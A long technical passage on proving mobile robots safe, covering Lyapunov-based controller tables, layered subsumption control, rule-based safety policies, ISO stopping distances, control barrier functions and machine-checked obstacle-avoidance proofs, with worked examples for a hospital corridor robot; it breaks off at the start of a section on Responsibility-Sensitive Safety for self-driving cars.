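In Direct Lyapunov Design, the designer chooses *V* first and then looks for actions that ensure it satisfies the stability theorem's conditions. Engineers usually start with a controller and then look for a *V* to prove it stable. The design method produces a table that gives an action for each state, which serves as what roboticists call a motor schema. Harper and Winfield illustrate the format with a robot that has to dock with a charging station from one particular side, so the actions in its table must take it round to that side before it closes in.

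Their six steps, filled in for the point mass, are as follows.

1. Write down a model of how the machine responds. The motors can accelerate the robot by up to 2 m/s² in either direction.
2. Choose the goal and the neighbourhood the controller has to cover. The goal is the charger, and the neighbourhood extends 2 m from it.
3. Lay a grid over the neighbourhood, for example one point for every 0.1 m of position and every 0.1 m/s of speed.
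4. At each grid point, choose the action that makes *V*″ most negative, and record the bounds on *V*′ and *V*″. At 1 m and 1 m/s outwards, accelerations of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 give a *V*″ of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the table entry is −2.
5. Turn the grid into a table in which each point represents the small cell around it.
6. Work backwards from the edge of the neighbourhood to find where the robot may safely start. At 2 m, *V* is 2. With *m* = 1 and *b* = 1, the robot can gain 0.5 on the way out, so it must start with *V* at or below 1.5, which means within 1.73 m.

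The sixth step needs a qualification because of the problem near the goal. Under full braking, *V*″ is at most −1 everywhere between 1 and 2 m from the goal, as long as *V*′ is at most 1. The result therefore covers robots that start between 1 and 1.73 m from the goal and are not moving away too fast.

A designer can also go wrong in step 4 by choosing the action that makes *V*″ = *v*² + *xa* most negative in every cell. That action is always to push towards the goal as hard as the motors can, so the robot turns back at 1.25 m, accelerates all the way to the charger, passes it at 2.2 m/s and stops 1.25 m beyond it. With no friction, the robot then repeats this for ever.

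Harper and Winfield avoid the problem by leaving part of the table blank. Where *V* is already falling, their module gives no command, which also lets other modules use the motors. If the point mass updates its action ten times a second, it stops at 1.25 m, receives one push, coasts in at 0.2 m/s and then moves back and forth within about 3 cm of the charger. This is strictly marginal stability rather than convergence, though it may well be good enough for charging.

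### Between the grid points

Harper and Winfield acknowledge that steps 3 and 4 are inductive, although the whole procedure was supposed to be deductive. They check the condition at a finite number of points and infer that it holds at all the others, so stability "is not strictly proven by this procedure". They add that the result should carry over between points where the motion varies smoothly, and that this was sufficient for initial experiments but not for safety-critical use.

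The objection matters in practice because an 8 cm strip of wet floor could lie between two grid points 10 cm apart. The brakes might hold at both points but slip on the strip.

A limit on how fast *V*″ can change extends the check to the states between grid points, which makes it deductive. The numbers in this example are again not from the paper. For the point mass under full braking, *V*″ = *v*² − 2*x*. At speeds up to 1 m/s, *V*″ changes by at most 2 for each metre of position and at most 2 for each metre per second of speed. With a grid spacing of 0.1, every state is within 0.05 m and 0.05 m/s of its nearest grid point, so *V*″ differs from its value at that point by at most 2 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.2.

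This 0.2 is the safety margin. If *V*″ is at or below −1 at every grid point along the robot's way out, it is at or below −0.8 everywhere in between. *V* then stays at or below 0.5 + 1/(2 × 0.8) = 1.125, and the robot stays within 1.5 m. This limit is slightly weaker, but the designer has proved it for every state, not only those on the grid.

| Grid spacing (m and m/s) | Points per 1 m × 1 m/s | Margin | *V*″ guaranteed between points | Proven limit on *x* |
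|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.0 | 0 | none |
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.63 m |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.50 m |
| 0.05 | 400 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1.45 m |

The number of points needed grows quickly with the number of variables. Halving the spacing multiplies it by four for two variables, such as position and speed, and by 64 for six. Taking ten values of each of six variables gives a million points.

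For machines whose equations are polynomials, Ahmadi and Parrilo use a method that needs no grid. A computer searches for a way to write −*V*′ as a sum of squares. If it finds one, −*V*′ cannot be negative at any state, because a sum of squares is never negative.

Either way, the doubt is now about whether the model is accurate. The limit of 2 per metre comes from assuming that the brakes deliver 2 m/s² everywhere, which in effect means assuming there is no wet strip. On a floor where they deliver only 1 m/s², *V*″ at the starting point is 0 and the proof fails.

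If the designers know the range of possible braking values, they can prove the result for the worst one. For braking between 1.5 and 2 m/s², the weakest *V*″ is −0.5, and the limit before any grid margin rises from 1.41 to 1.73 m. Tedrake treats uncertainty similarly, by looking for one *V* that works for every value of an unknown parameter. If the cubic term in the earlier example can vary from 0.75 to 1.5 times its nominal size, the range of starting points that are guaranteed to return to zero shrinks from 1 to about 0.82 on either side.

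### Liveness as convergence

To use stability in a safety argument, an engineer has to connect it to the properties a certifier cares about. Harper and Winfield do this with two equivalences that they assert as definitions. Liveness is asymptotic stability, with the task's goal as the state the system converges on, and safety is instability about the hazard.

The first works reasonably well. If every path from a stated region leads to the charger, the robot will reach the charger from anywhere in that region. Convergence alone does not limit how long this takes. Under the stronger condition that *V*′ ≤ −α*V* for some positive number α, *V* shrinks at least as fast as e^(−α*t*), and the designer can calculate the longest the robot could take to get within any given distance of the charger.

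The equivalence also requires a task with an end state, and wandering about a ward to look for spillages has none. Harper and Winfield recognise that their table format will not suit every module.

### Is leaving a hazard the same as never entering it?

The second equivalence, between instability about a hazardous state and continuous avoidance of it, is much weaker. Harper and Winfield reason that an unstable system's path always leaves the neighbourhood of the hazardous state. But a robot can leave that neighbourhood only if it has been inside, and for a hazard such as a patient in the corridor, entering even once is unacceptable.

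Instability in the usual sense is weaker still, because it requires only that some paths starting arbitrarily near the state move away from it. Suppose a patient is sitting on the floor at the origin. The robot's rule makes its distance *y* along the corridor shrink, *y*′ = −*y*, and its distance *x* to one side grow, *x*′ = *x*. The origin is unstable, and nearly every path that starts close to it eventually moves away. But if the robot starts 1 m up the corridor and 1 cm to the side, the product *xy* stays at 0.01, so the robot passes about 14 cm from the patient's centre before it veers off. If it starts exactly in line with the patient, it heads straight for them.

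*Complete Instability of Differential Inclusions using Lyapunov Methods*, by Braun, Grüne and Kellett, also proposes making obstacles unstable through feedback, but uses the stronger notion of complete instability, in which every path that starts near the obstacle must get away. This removes the paths that lead into the patient. However, a safety property requires a minimum distance that the robot never crosses.

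Harper and Winfield seem to have recognised this. Their second-order instability theorem, which they described as work in progress, was meant to show that the system would never come closer to a hazard than a distance the designer could determine. That is the right property to prove, though "instability" is a poor name for it.

A theorem of this kind follows from the first one by reversing the signs. Let *D* be the gap between the corridor robot and a stationary person, closing at a rate of at most *m*, and suppose the brakes keep *D*″ at or above *b* while the gap is closing. Then *D* never falls below *D*₀ − *m*²/(2*b*). A robot that starts braking 1 m away at 1 m/s, decelerating at 2 m/s², stops 0.75 m from the person. At 2 m/s, it stops just as it touches the person. The gap is directly proportional to position, unlike *x*²/2, so the condition does not weaken as the robot gets close.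 This is the stopping principle again. Barrier functions, which certify that a system never enters a forbidden region, generalise it.

Harper and Winfield's published procedure, Direct Lyapunov Design, never selects an action because it leads away from a hazard, and they state that its tables do not have provable safety properties. The flight simulation in the same paper tested only liveness. The abstract of a companion paper, Harper and Winfield (2006), in *Designing intelligent control systems for safety critical applications*, nevertheless describes the method as one that proves "system safety properties". Judging by the fuller paper, the method was meant to provide such proofs but did not yet do so.

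Liveness and safety are separate properties in Lyapunov terms. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (2020) points out that the set of states from which a system converges on its goal can overlap the unsafe set. Conversely, in *Handling Control System Uncertainty* (2026), a simulated point whose controller guaranteed only avoidance got stuck far from its goal after a new unsafe region appeared.

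Combining the two properties can also require a discontinuous controller, one whose action changes abruptly with position. If a bed stands between the robot and the charger, the robot has to pass on one side or the other. Under a continuous rule, starting points on the left lead round to the left and those on the right lead round to the right, but from some point between them the robot does neither and never arrives. Braun and Kellett, in *On (the existence of) Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions*, criticise an earlier method for overlooking this need. Harper and Winfield's format could at least express the choice of side, because a table of actions can switch abruptly from one cell to the next.

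## How are several behaviours combined, and did it work?

Most robots need several behaviours, which have to share the motors. The corridor robot delivers linen, steers round trolleys and returns to its charger, all with the same wheels. Even if an engineer has proved that each behaviour module reaches its goal when it controls the wheels alone, that proof can fail once another module can take over. Harper and Winfield tried to derive rules for sharing from their stability theorems, and applied them to an existing type of controller, the subsumption architecture.

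### Layers and switches

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, proposed the subsumption architecture in 1986. Its behaviour modules run at the same time and form layers, in which higher-priority modules override lower-priority ones. In Brooks's standard example, the bottom layer makes the robot avoid objects, the second makes it wander and the third builds maps. Engineers can add a layer to a working robot without redesigning the layers below.

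A suppression switch connects two modules to a motor. It passes on the higher-priority module's command if there is one, and the lower-priority module's command otherwise. Brooks later wrote that there had been "no decent mathematical analysis" of these ideas, and that such an analysis would require very deep insights.

Harper and Winfield compared seven architectures, mainly by how easily a safety engineer could analyse their faults. They chose the colony-style architecture, a version of Brooks's design that Connell had developed for the can-collecting robot. In this version, every module works independently of those above it, so a fault has fewer ways to spread.

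An engineer can also trace a wrong movement back to its cause. If the corridor robot turns into a wall, the engineer can see from the switches which module's command reached the wheels, and from that module's table which sensor reading produced it. Some other architectures add the modules' commands together. If one module steers left round a trolley and another steers right, the robot may drive straight into it, although neither module is faulty.

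The circuitry can be simple too. A table of actions has no memory, so the same readings always produce the same command. Plain logic gates could therefore implement it without a processor or program, and simpler hardware has fewer ways to fail. Harper and Winfield had not yet built such a circuit. Their example has two inputs with 16 values each, which makes 256 cells. Six inputs at the same resolution would make about 17 million cells, so the hardware would stay simple only if many neighbouring cells shared an action.

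### Why a module must sometimes do nothing

A module that gave a command in every situation would permanently cut off all the modules below it. Connell's modules avoid this by using partial control laws, which give a command only for some sensor readings.

The designer can use the second-order stability theorem to decide where to leave the gaps, because the module has to act only when *V*, its measure of distance from its goal, stops falling. The module doesn't need to act while *V* is falling, whether the cause is a lower module or the robot's own momentum.

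Suppose the charging module has priority over the wall-following module. As long as following the wall brings the robot closer to the charger, the charging module gives no command. If the wall turns into a side corridor that leads away from the charger, *V* starts to rise and the charging module takes over.

Harper and Winfield call this "dynamical subsumption", to distinguish it from subsumption in logic. One theorem logically subsumes another if it reaches the same conclusion from fewer conditions. Where *V* is falling, Lyapunov's original theorem needs no condition on *V*″, so it subsumes the second-order theorem. In this logical sense the lower layers partly subsume the higher ones, because they may already achieve the higher layers' goals.

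But a module that does nothing whenever *V* is falling may never reach its goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lower module drives the robot towards a spot 2 m from the charger, at a speed in metres per second equal to half its distance from that spot in metres. If the robot starts 5 m from the charger, *V* keeps falling, but ever more slowly, so the charging module never acts and the robot never charges.

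In practice, the sensors would eventually register no movement and the charging module would take over. A more reliable solution is to require *V* to fall at some minimum rate, such as *V*′ ≤ −0.1*V*. The charging module would then take over about 2.2 m from the charger.

### The Diminishing Activity Principle

When a higher module takes over, the lower module's task drifts away from its goal. Harper and Winfield treat this as a disturbance. They rely on the known result that a system which converges uniformly on its goal will at least stay near it if disturbances are limited. To keep the disturbance small, their first rule for combining modules, the Diminishing Activity Principle, is that the higher a module's priority, the smaller the share of time it should be active.

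The proof compares the two ways of ordering a pair of modules. If the upper module is active for a fraction *R* of the time, and the two modules' timing is unrelated, it is also active for a fraction *R* of the time that the lower module would otherwise control the motors. The lower module therefore loses a fraction *R* of its activity. To minimise this loss, the designer gives priority to the module that is active for the smaller fraction of the time.

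If one module is active 25% of the time and another 75% of the time, they need the motors for 15 and 45 minutes of an hour, respectively. The first row of the table is the case in the proof.

| Timing of the two modules | Overlap per hour | Loss to the 25% module if the 75% module has priority | Loss to the 75% module if the 25% module has priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 11.25 min | 75% | 25% |
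| 25% module active only when the other is | 15 min | 100% | 33% |
| Never active together | 0 min | 0% | 0% |

In practice, modules are often active at related times, since one trolley in the corridor can activate several. This changes the size of the losses but not the ranking, because the overlap is the same whichever module has priority and is always a larger share of the less active module's time.

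However, this also means that both orders lose the same number of minutes. The order determines only which module loses them, and the principle does not depend on what that module does. Suppose that on a quiet ward the module that steers round people is active 25% of the time and the delivery module 75%. The principle gives priority to steering round people, which is also what a safety engineer would choose. On a crowded ward the figures might be reversed, and the delivery module would then override the one that avoids people.

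If designers could measure how much each lost minute matters, they would give priority to the module whose lost minutes matter more. The share of time each module is active would not affect that choice.

A module's activity also depends partly on the order of the modules. A module that others keep interrupting has more to correct, so it may become more active than when the designers measured it.

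An average also does not limit how long a single interruption lasts. A module that is active 25% of the time might act for one second in every four or for 15 minutes in every hour. At 1 m/s, the robot could travel 1 m during the shorter interruption and 900 m during the longer one. The stability result requires limited disturbances, and the Diminishing Activity Principle alone does not ensure them.

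### Protection modules

The second rule limits where a higher module can take the system. The proof for each module covers only a certain region, such as the area within 2 m of the charger. If a higher module takes the robot outside that region and then stops giving commands, nothing guarantees what the lower module will do next. Harper and Winfield therefore pair each task module, which they call an achievement module, with a protection module. The protection module overrides the rest of the controller when the system would otherwise leave the region, and gives no command while the system remains inside.

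A protection module has to act before the robot reaches the boundary. If the corridor robot is moving away from the charger at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², it needs 0.25 m to stop, so the module must start braking by 1.75 m to keep the robot within 2 m.

Higher layers override lower ones among achievement modules, but lower layers take priority among protection modules. Engineers can therefore add a new layer without invalidating the proofs for the layers it builds on. However, when two protection modules conflict, the higher layer loses its guarantee.

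Protection modules keep the robot inside the region where a proof holds. They do not directly protect people, because a patient may well be lying inside that region. Harper and Winfield derived the limits for the modules in their experiment from the equations of flight, but they offer no proof that the modules enforced those limits.

### The simulated Cessna

Harper and Winfield tested the whole method on a simulated Cessna 182, a light aircraft. The model described the aircraft's motion with twelve differential equations and treated the Earth as flat. The goal was straight and level flight at 67 m/s, about 240 km/h, with no sideslip.

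The controller had a lower layer for velocity and an upper layer for attitude (where the aircraft points and how far it tilts). The velocity modules satisfied Lyapunov's original theorem and gave a command in every state, so they were always active and had to go at the bottom. The main attitude module, Level Out, relied on the second-order theorem and gave no command in some states. The controller also had protection modules, including one for minimum airspeed.

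The aircraft's attitude always converged on a small region around the goal, level flight, from a variety of starting conditions, but it never settled exactly on the goal. In one run, it first moved away from the goal and then turned back, as the second-order theorem allows. The velocities changed fairly smoothly at first and then became very noisy close to the goal.

The complete system was marginally stable, although each module was meant to be asymptotically stable. Harper and Winfield still concluded that they had established liveness, because they had proved the individual modules stable. That conclusion is too strong, since they define liveness as asymptotic stability and acknowledge that checking a grid of points does not strictly prove it. Staying close to level flight may still be good enough for a cruise control.

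They attributed the failure to settle to interference between the modules. That is plausible, but the tables could also be the cause. The point mass in the charging example kept moving back and forth within about 3 cm of its charger, with no other module to disturb it. Running each layer alone would have helped separate the two explanations, but they report no such test.

Their explanation for the noisy velocities has a similar weakness. They suggested that the velocity modules responded to every small disturbance because those modules had a command for every state, whereas the attitude module responded only when necessary. But the velocity layer also had lower priority, so the attitude layer could interrupt it. The experiment changed both at once, so it cannot show which mattered more.

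### What the experiment left out

Harper and Winfield tested only liveness, because they had not finished the instability theorem they needed for safety. This was the largest gap in an approach intended for safety-critical systems.

They also assumed that the engine and control surfaces responded instantly, and warned that the modules might not achieve their goals on a real aircraft. Even a short delay can matter. If the corridor robot's brakes took 0.2 seconds to engage, its stopping distance from 1 m/s would increase from 0.25 m to 0.45 m.

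Harper and Winfield hoped that third-order or higher stability theorems would handle slow actuators and make the motion smoother. A more standard approach is to include the actuator's current position in the system's state, just as including velocity in *V* solved the earlier problem with motors that push.

A theory of layers was also missing. Brooks's layers are supposed to give the robot abilities that no single module has. Harper and Winfield's rules limit interference between modules, but do not specify which modules a designer should combine to produce a required ability.

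### Safety rules on top

Later work at Bristol kept the idea of overriding unsafe commands but dropped the stability theorems. *Safety control architecture for personal robots* (Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, 2010) proposed separating safety from the robot's tasks. Simple, reactive safety modules would have priority over the modules that planned and carried out tasks. A module's purpose would therefore determine its priority, regardless of how often it was active.

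The same four researchers, including Harper, developed this into a design they called safety-driven control. *Building Safer Robots* (Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) describes a controller with a safety layer made of "safety policies", which are rules that allow, slow or stop particular movements according to sensor readings. Only one task controller runs at a time. If several policies apply to the same movement, the robot follows the most severe restriction, and if two contradict each other, it stops.

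One policy comes from ISO 13855, a standard on how far safeguards must be from machinery. It lets the robot move near a person only if

robot speed × stopping time + minimum distance < distance to the person.

A programmer can use this form of the stopping principle directly. The rule is also cautious. At 1 m/s with braking of 2 m/s², the corridor robot takes half a second to stop, so the rule allows 0.5 m for braking, twice the 0.25 m the robot needs.

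Policies only restrict movement, whereas a protection module can actively steer the system back. Policies suit a wheeled robot that can usually stop safely, but they would not suit the Cessna, which cannot stop in mid-air.

Woodman and colleagues derived their policies from a hazard analysis. They broke the robot's task into steps, used a set of keywords to identify how each step could go wrong, and consulted a checklist of hazards in factories, restaurants and homes. For a robot that sorts parts, this produced 22 policies: three abort the task, fourteen stop some or all movements, and five slow the robot down. Seven came from the checklist, including one that stops the robot when the floor is too wet. The checklist was useful because a condition like a wet floor can invalidate a braking proof, though the researchers accept that it cannot cover every hazard.

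### How the safety policies performed

The trials in the 2012 paper used a simulated PeopleBot, a commercial mobile robot, although the abstract refers to experiments with a PeopleBot. The robot had to collect parts, inspect them and carry them 3 m to one of two conveyors. In a second version of the task, it also took parts from a person.

Woodman and colleagues tested the safety layer by introducing faults. While the robot was standing at a table, 72 seconds into the task, they made its controller send a command to drive forward. The policy for tables blocked the command and the robot did not hit the table, which they acknowledge was the expected result. The test shows that the override worked in that case, and that the robot can stay safe even if its task controller has faults. It does not show whether the 22 policies cover the hazards that matter.

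Delay was a more informative measurement. Over 20 trials, the safety layer took an average of 218 milliseconds to restrict the robot after a person stepped in front of it. At its top speed of 0.15 m/s, the robot would travel about 3.3 cm in that time. The corridor robot, travelling at 1 m/s, would cover 22 cm before it began to brake, and would stop after about 47 cm. A safety argument would also need the longest possible delay, which an average of 20 trials does not provide.

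The other trials concerned unreliable sensors. Each policy requires a minimum confidence in the sensor readings, and the designers set this according to the risk. For example, a robot carrying an object must slow down if it is only 25% confident that a person is present. The system calculates confidence from several readings as

confidence = 2*r* − σ/*n*,

where *r* is the confidence the policy requires, *n* is the number of readings and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they differ. When the researchers introduced two brief errors into a distance sensor, the readings disagreed, the confidence fell below the required 0.7 and the policy took effect. When the sensor stopped producing readings altogether, the system reported a failure.

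The formula has serious weaknesses, however. A sensor stuck at 900 mm gives identical readings, so σ is zero and the confidence is at its maximum. The result also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose *r* is 0.7 and four readings are 900, 900, 900 and 1,000 mm. Their standard deviation is 50 mm, so the confidence is 1.4 − 12.5 = −11.1 and the policy takes effect. In metres, the same readings give a confidence of 1.4 − 0.0125, or about 1.39, so the error goes undetected.

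The printed rule for this trial is also wrong. According to the text, the robot should stop if an obstacle is closer than 200 mm *or* if confidence falls below 0.7. The rule stops it only if the obstacle is closer than 200 mm *and* confidence is at least 0.7, so the robot could keep driving towards a nearby obstacle whenever the sensor was unreliable. The rule is short enough for a reader to spot the mistake.

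Another danger Woodman and colleagues identify in their design is that the safety and control layers can share a sensor. If a speed sensor reads too low, the controller may accelerate and the safety layer may not detect the error. The layers are then not independent, even though they are separate in the software. Woodman's later doctoral thesis, *Novel approaches for the safety of human-robot interaction* (2013), reports experiments on physical hardware as well as in simulation, and concludes that the robot performed its tasks safely while remaining available for work most of the time.

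### The missing theorem

Harper and Winfield expected to derive the instability theorem by adapting their stability proofs "in the inverse sense", but they do not appear to have published it. Chetaev's theorem, a classical result (included in lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science), already gave a way to prove instability. But a safety proof needs a guaranteed minimum distance, which ordinary instability does not provide. The 2012 paper on safety-driven control did not supply the missing theorem either, since it does not use Lyapunov's theory or cite the 2006 methodology.

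Harper's research moved towards finding hazards and testing for them. In the staff profile *Dr Chris Harper*, Harper describes helping to write ISO 13482, the first international safety standard for mobile service robots, and to develop Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, a method for assessing autonomous systems. Since 2019, Harper has worked mainly on safety testing methods, including simulations that automatically check whether a robot has broken a stated rule. Testing was impractical as the only evidence of safety, according to the 2004 thesis, but a simulator can at least check rules that engineers have derived in advance.

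## How is a robot proved to stay out of danger?

A mobile robot can kill someone without any of its parts failing. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) gives the example of a robot that cannot stop early for moving obstacles. The corridor robot's designers therefore need to work out how far from a person the robot must start to stop, and then show that the controller respects that distance at every moment, as long as the people around the robot keep within stated limits.

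### How early the corridor robot must stop

In most of the calculations so far, the person in front of the robot stood still. Suppose the person now walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The robot travels at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s². It must stop before the two meet.

1. The robot reacts for 0.2 s and brakes for 1.5/2 = 0.75 s, so it needs 0.95 s to stop.
2. While reacting, it travels 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 m.
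3. While braking, it travels 1.5²/(2 × 2) = 0.56 m.
4. Meanwhile the person walks 1.6 × 0.95 = 1.52 m.
5. The robot must therefore begin to stop when the gap is 0.30 + 0.56 + 1.52 = 2.38 m.

The person's walking accounts for nearly two thirds of this distance. Woodman and colleagues' safety policy multiplied the robot's own speed by its stopping time, which would give 1.43 m plus a fixed minimum. That is cautious for someone standing still but may be almost a metre short for someone walking.

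The walking speed comes from ISO 13855, the standard on which Woodman and colleagues based their policy. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for arms and hands. It also includes the 2024 edition's formula for machines that move. With the corridor robot's figures, that formula again gives 2.38 m, before supplements for reach and measurement error are added.

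The standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), does not account for running, jumping or falling, and it applies to protecting people aged 14 and over. A child running at 3 m/s would cover 2.85 m in the 0.95 seconds, so on a children's ward the robot would have to begin stopping when the child was 3.71 m away.

The same equation, solved for speed, gives the corollary about how far the robot can see. Faroni, Beschi and Pedrocchi (2022), in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, take it from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people. If *K* is the person's speed, *b* the braking, *T* the reaction time, *S* the distance the robot can see and *C* an allowance for sensor error, the highest safe speed is

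√(*K*² + (*bT*)² + 2*b*(*S* − *C*)) − *bT* − *K*.

With a sensing range of 4 m and no sensor error, the formula gives √(2.56 + 0.16 + 16) − 0.4 − 1.6, or about 2.3 m/s. The table lists the results for shorter views, such as those at a corner, with speeds rounded down.

| Distance the robot can see | Top speed if people may walk towards it | Top speed if nobody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.17 m/s | 1.06 m/s |
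| 1 m | 0.59 m/s | 1.63 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.27 m/s | 2.45 m/s |
| 4 m | 2.32 m/s | 3.61 m/s |

If the robot can see less than 0.32 m, it must not move, because a person could cover that distance before the robot reacted.

Robots can work closer to people if they react faster and measure more. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes systems that calculate every position a robot arm and a person could reach. With these systems, the arm can keep working about 0.2 m from a person if sensors continuously measure the person's pose.

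According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, moved the separation formulas from the technical specification into a normative annex, so a robot now has to satisfy them to comply with the standard.

### Barrier functions

The calculation so far covers one braking manoeuvre, but a proof must also cover everything the robot does between manoeuvres. A barrier function *h* does this by giving every state a number that is non-negative when the state is safe. The designer then has to show that *h* never drops below zero.

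*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s. For a suitably smooth *h*, a system that starts safe stays safe exactly when *h*′ ≥ 0 at every state where *h* = 0. The theorem restricts the system only at the edge of the safe region, so it gives a controller no guidance before the system gets there. Some later methods required *h*′ ≥ 0 everywhere, which is safe but much too strict, because the corridor robot could never move closer to anyone.

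The modern condition is

*h*′ ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive number. It lets *h* fall quickly when there is plenty of room and ever more slowly as the room runs out. To see why *h* cannot become negative, consider *h* multiplied by e^(α*t*). Its rate of change is (*h*′ + α*h*)e^(α*t*), which the condition keeps at or above zero. The product therefore never falls below its starting value *h*(0), so *h* is always at least *h*(0)e^(−α*t*). This may become tiny but never reaches zero.

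If a sensor error pushes the robot into a state where *h* is negative, −α*h* is positive, so the condition forces *h* to rise again. Ames and colleagues also state a converse for bounded safe regions. If some controller can keep the system in such a region, *h* satisfies a condition of this form, with α*h* replaced by an increasing function of *h*.

Like Harper and Winfield, Ames and colleagues treat asymptotic stability as an example of liveness. But they define safety as never leaving a set of states. This definition provides the minimum distance that Harper and Winfield's missing theorem was meant to guarantee.

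### A filter for unsafe commands

The obvious choice of *h* for the corridor robot is the gap *D*, but the motors cannot immediately change how fast the gap is closing. One solution that Ames and colleagues describe is to pick an evasive manoeuvre and let *h* be the smallest margin the robot would have if it began that manoeuvre now. If the manoeuvre is full braking while the person keeps walking, and *v* is the robot's speed, then

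*h* = *D* − *v*²/(2*b*) − *Kv*/*b*.

This is the gap that will remain when the robot has stopped. Full braking keeps *h* constant, because it uses up only the distance that the formula has already subtracted. The brakes can therefore always satisfy the condition while the robot is moving. For any other acceleration *a*, with braking counted as negative, *h*′ = −(*v* + *K*)(1 + *a*/*b*), and the condition becomes

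*a* ≤ *b*(α*h*/(*v* + *K*) − 1).

A programmer can use this inequality as a filter between the planner and the motors. The filter passes on any command that satisfies the inequality and replaces any other with the nearest command that does. With several motors, the nearest command is the one with the smallest sum of squared changes, and a standard optimisation routine finds it many times a second.

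Suppose α is 2 per second and the planner commands a steady 1.5 m/s while a person approaches. The filter does nothing until the gap shrinks to 3.31 m. If the robot is still moving at 1.5 m/s when the gap is 2.5 m, *h* is 0.74 m and the filter makes it brake at 1.05 m/s², about half the maximum braking. At 1.76 m, *h* is zero and the robot has to brake fully. A larger α would let the robot keep its speed for longer and then make it brake harder.

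This proof assumes that the brakes respond at once. To allow for the 0.2-second delay, the designers have to subtract another (*v* + *K*)*T*, or 0.62 m at this speed, from *h*. The proof also applies only while the robot is moving, because braking can't prevent a person from walking into a robot that has already stopped.

Ames and colleagues report that barrier functions kept small wheeled robots in their lane and at a set distance behind another robot and, in simulation, made a two-legged robot place its feet on stepping stones. Finding *h* for a complicated machine is hard. Computers can search for a polynomial *h*, much as they search for Lyapunov functions, but Ames and colleagues note that the search has to alternate between parts of the problem because the unknowns are multiplied together.

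### Proving the program and the motion together

A robot's controller makes a decision, the robot moves for a fraction of a second, and the controller decides again. Engineers call this mixture of separate decisions and continuous motion a hybrid system. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves obstacle avoidance for such systems with KeYmaera, a program that checks each step of a proof.

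In each cycle of the model, the obstacle may take any direction and any speed up to a limit *V*. The robot then brakes, stays where it is if it has already stopped, or accelerates along a new curve, which it may do only if its distance from the obstacle passes a test. The robot and the obstacle then move for at most ε seconds before the next cycle. Because the model leaves these choices open, the theorem covers every controller whose decisions fit the model, so a programmer can improve the route planner within those limits without repeating the proof.

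The proof depends on an invariant, a statement that stays true through every cycle. For moving obstacles, the invariant is that whenever the robot is moving, the gap is larger than *v*²/(2*b*) + *Vv*/*b*. In the language of barrier functions, *h* is positive. The argument has three parts:

- The invariant is true at the start, because the robot is stationary.
- Braking keeps it true, since the robot uses up only distance it has already allowed for.
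- Accelerating keeps it true, because the test allows acceleration only if the robot could still brake in time after another ε seconds.

If the robot can accelerate at up to *A*, the test requires a gap larger than

*v*²/(2*b*) + *Vv*/*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε(*v* + *V*)).

With the corridor robot's figures and *A* = 0, this is again 2.38 m. If the robot might be accelerating at 1 m/s² when the person appears, it is 2.72 m.

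Mitsch and colleagues prove several versions of safety, which differ in how much the robot guarantees and how much it assumes about others. The distances in the table are for the corridor robot at 1.5 m/s with *A* = 0.

| Version | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never hits a stationary obstacle | Nothing else moves | 0.86 m |
| Passive safety | It never hits anything while it is moving | Nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s | 2.38 m |
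| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves others enough room to stop | Others also react and brake at least as well as stated | 4.78 m |

Passive safety allows the robot to stop right in front of a hospital bed that cannot stop in time. Passive friendly safety prevents this by adding the bed's stopping distance to the separation the robot must keep. The required separation of 4.78 m includes 2.40 m for the bed, assuming a porter who pushes it at 1.6 m/s, takes 0.7 seconds to react and slows down at 1 m/s². A robot whose sensors reach only 4 m would have to slow to about 1 m/s to meet this requirement.

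Another version, passive orientation safety, is for robots that cannot see all around them. The robot is responsible only for collisions with obstacles in its field of view, so anyone who walks into it from behind is responsible for that collision. However, the robot must always be able to stop before it leaves the area it has seen.

Mitsch and colleagues also proved variants for position errors and weak brakes. KeYmaera carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically, but people had to supply the invariants, which are the crucial ideas. The researchers simplified the geometry to keep the arithmetic manageable. The robot measures distance along whichever of two fixed axes gives the larger value, so for a person on the diagonal it keeps up to 41% more distance than it needs.

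The machine-checked proof covers the formulas but not the numbers calculated from them. In the paper's examples for moving obstacles, the printed distances are the same as those for stationary obstacles. For a robot and an obstacle that each move at 1 m/s, with acceleration and braking of 1 m/s² and a cycle of 0.05 seconds, the table gives 0.61 m, but the formula gives 1.70 m. The theorem would not cover a robot built using the table's distance.

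### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

On a road, even a perfect driver can be hit. A car with others on every side can do nothing to ensure that none of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, therefore set out to prove that a car never *causes* a crash. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and like Harper they wanted an argument that did not depend on test mileage. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

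1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give you.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

The first rule requires a safe distance. The worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating, and that the rear car then brakes only gently. If the speeds are *v*ᵣ for the rear car and *v*₀ for the front car, the rear car needs a gap of

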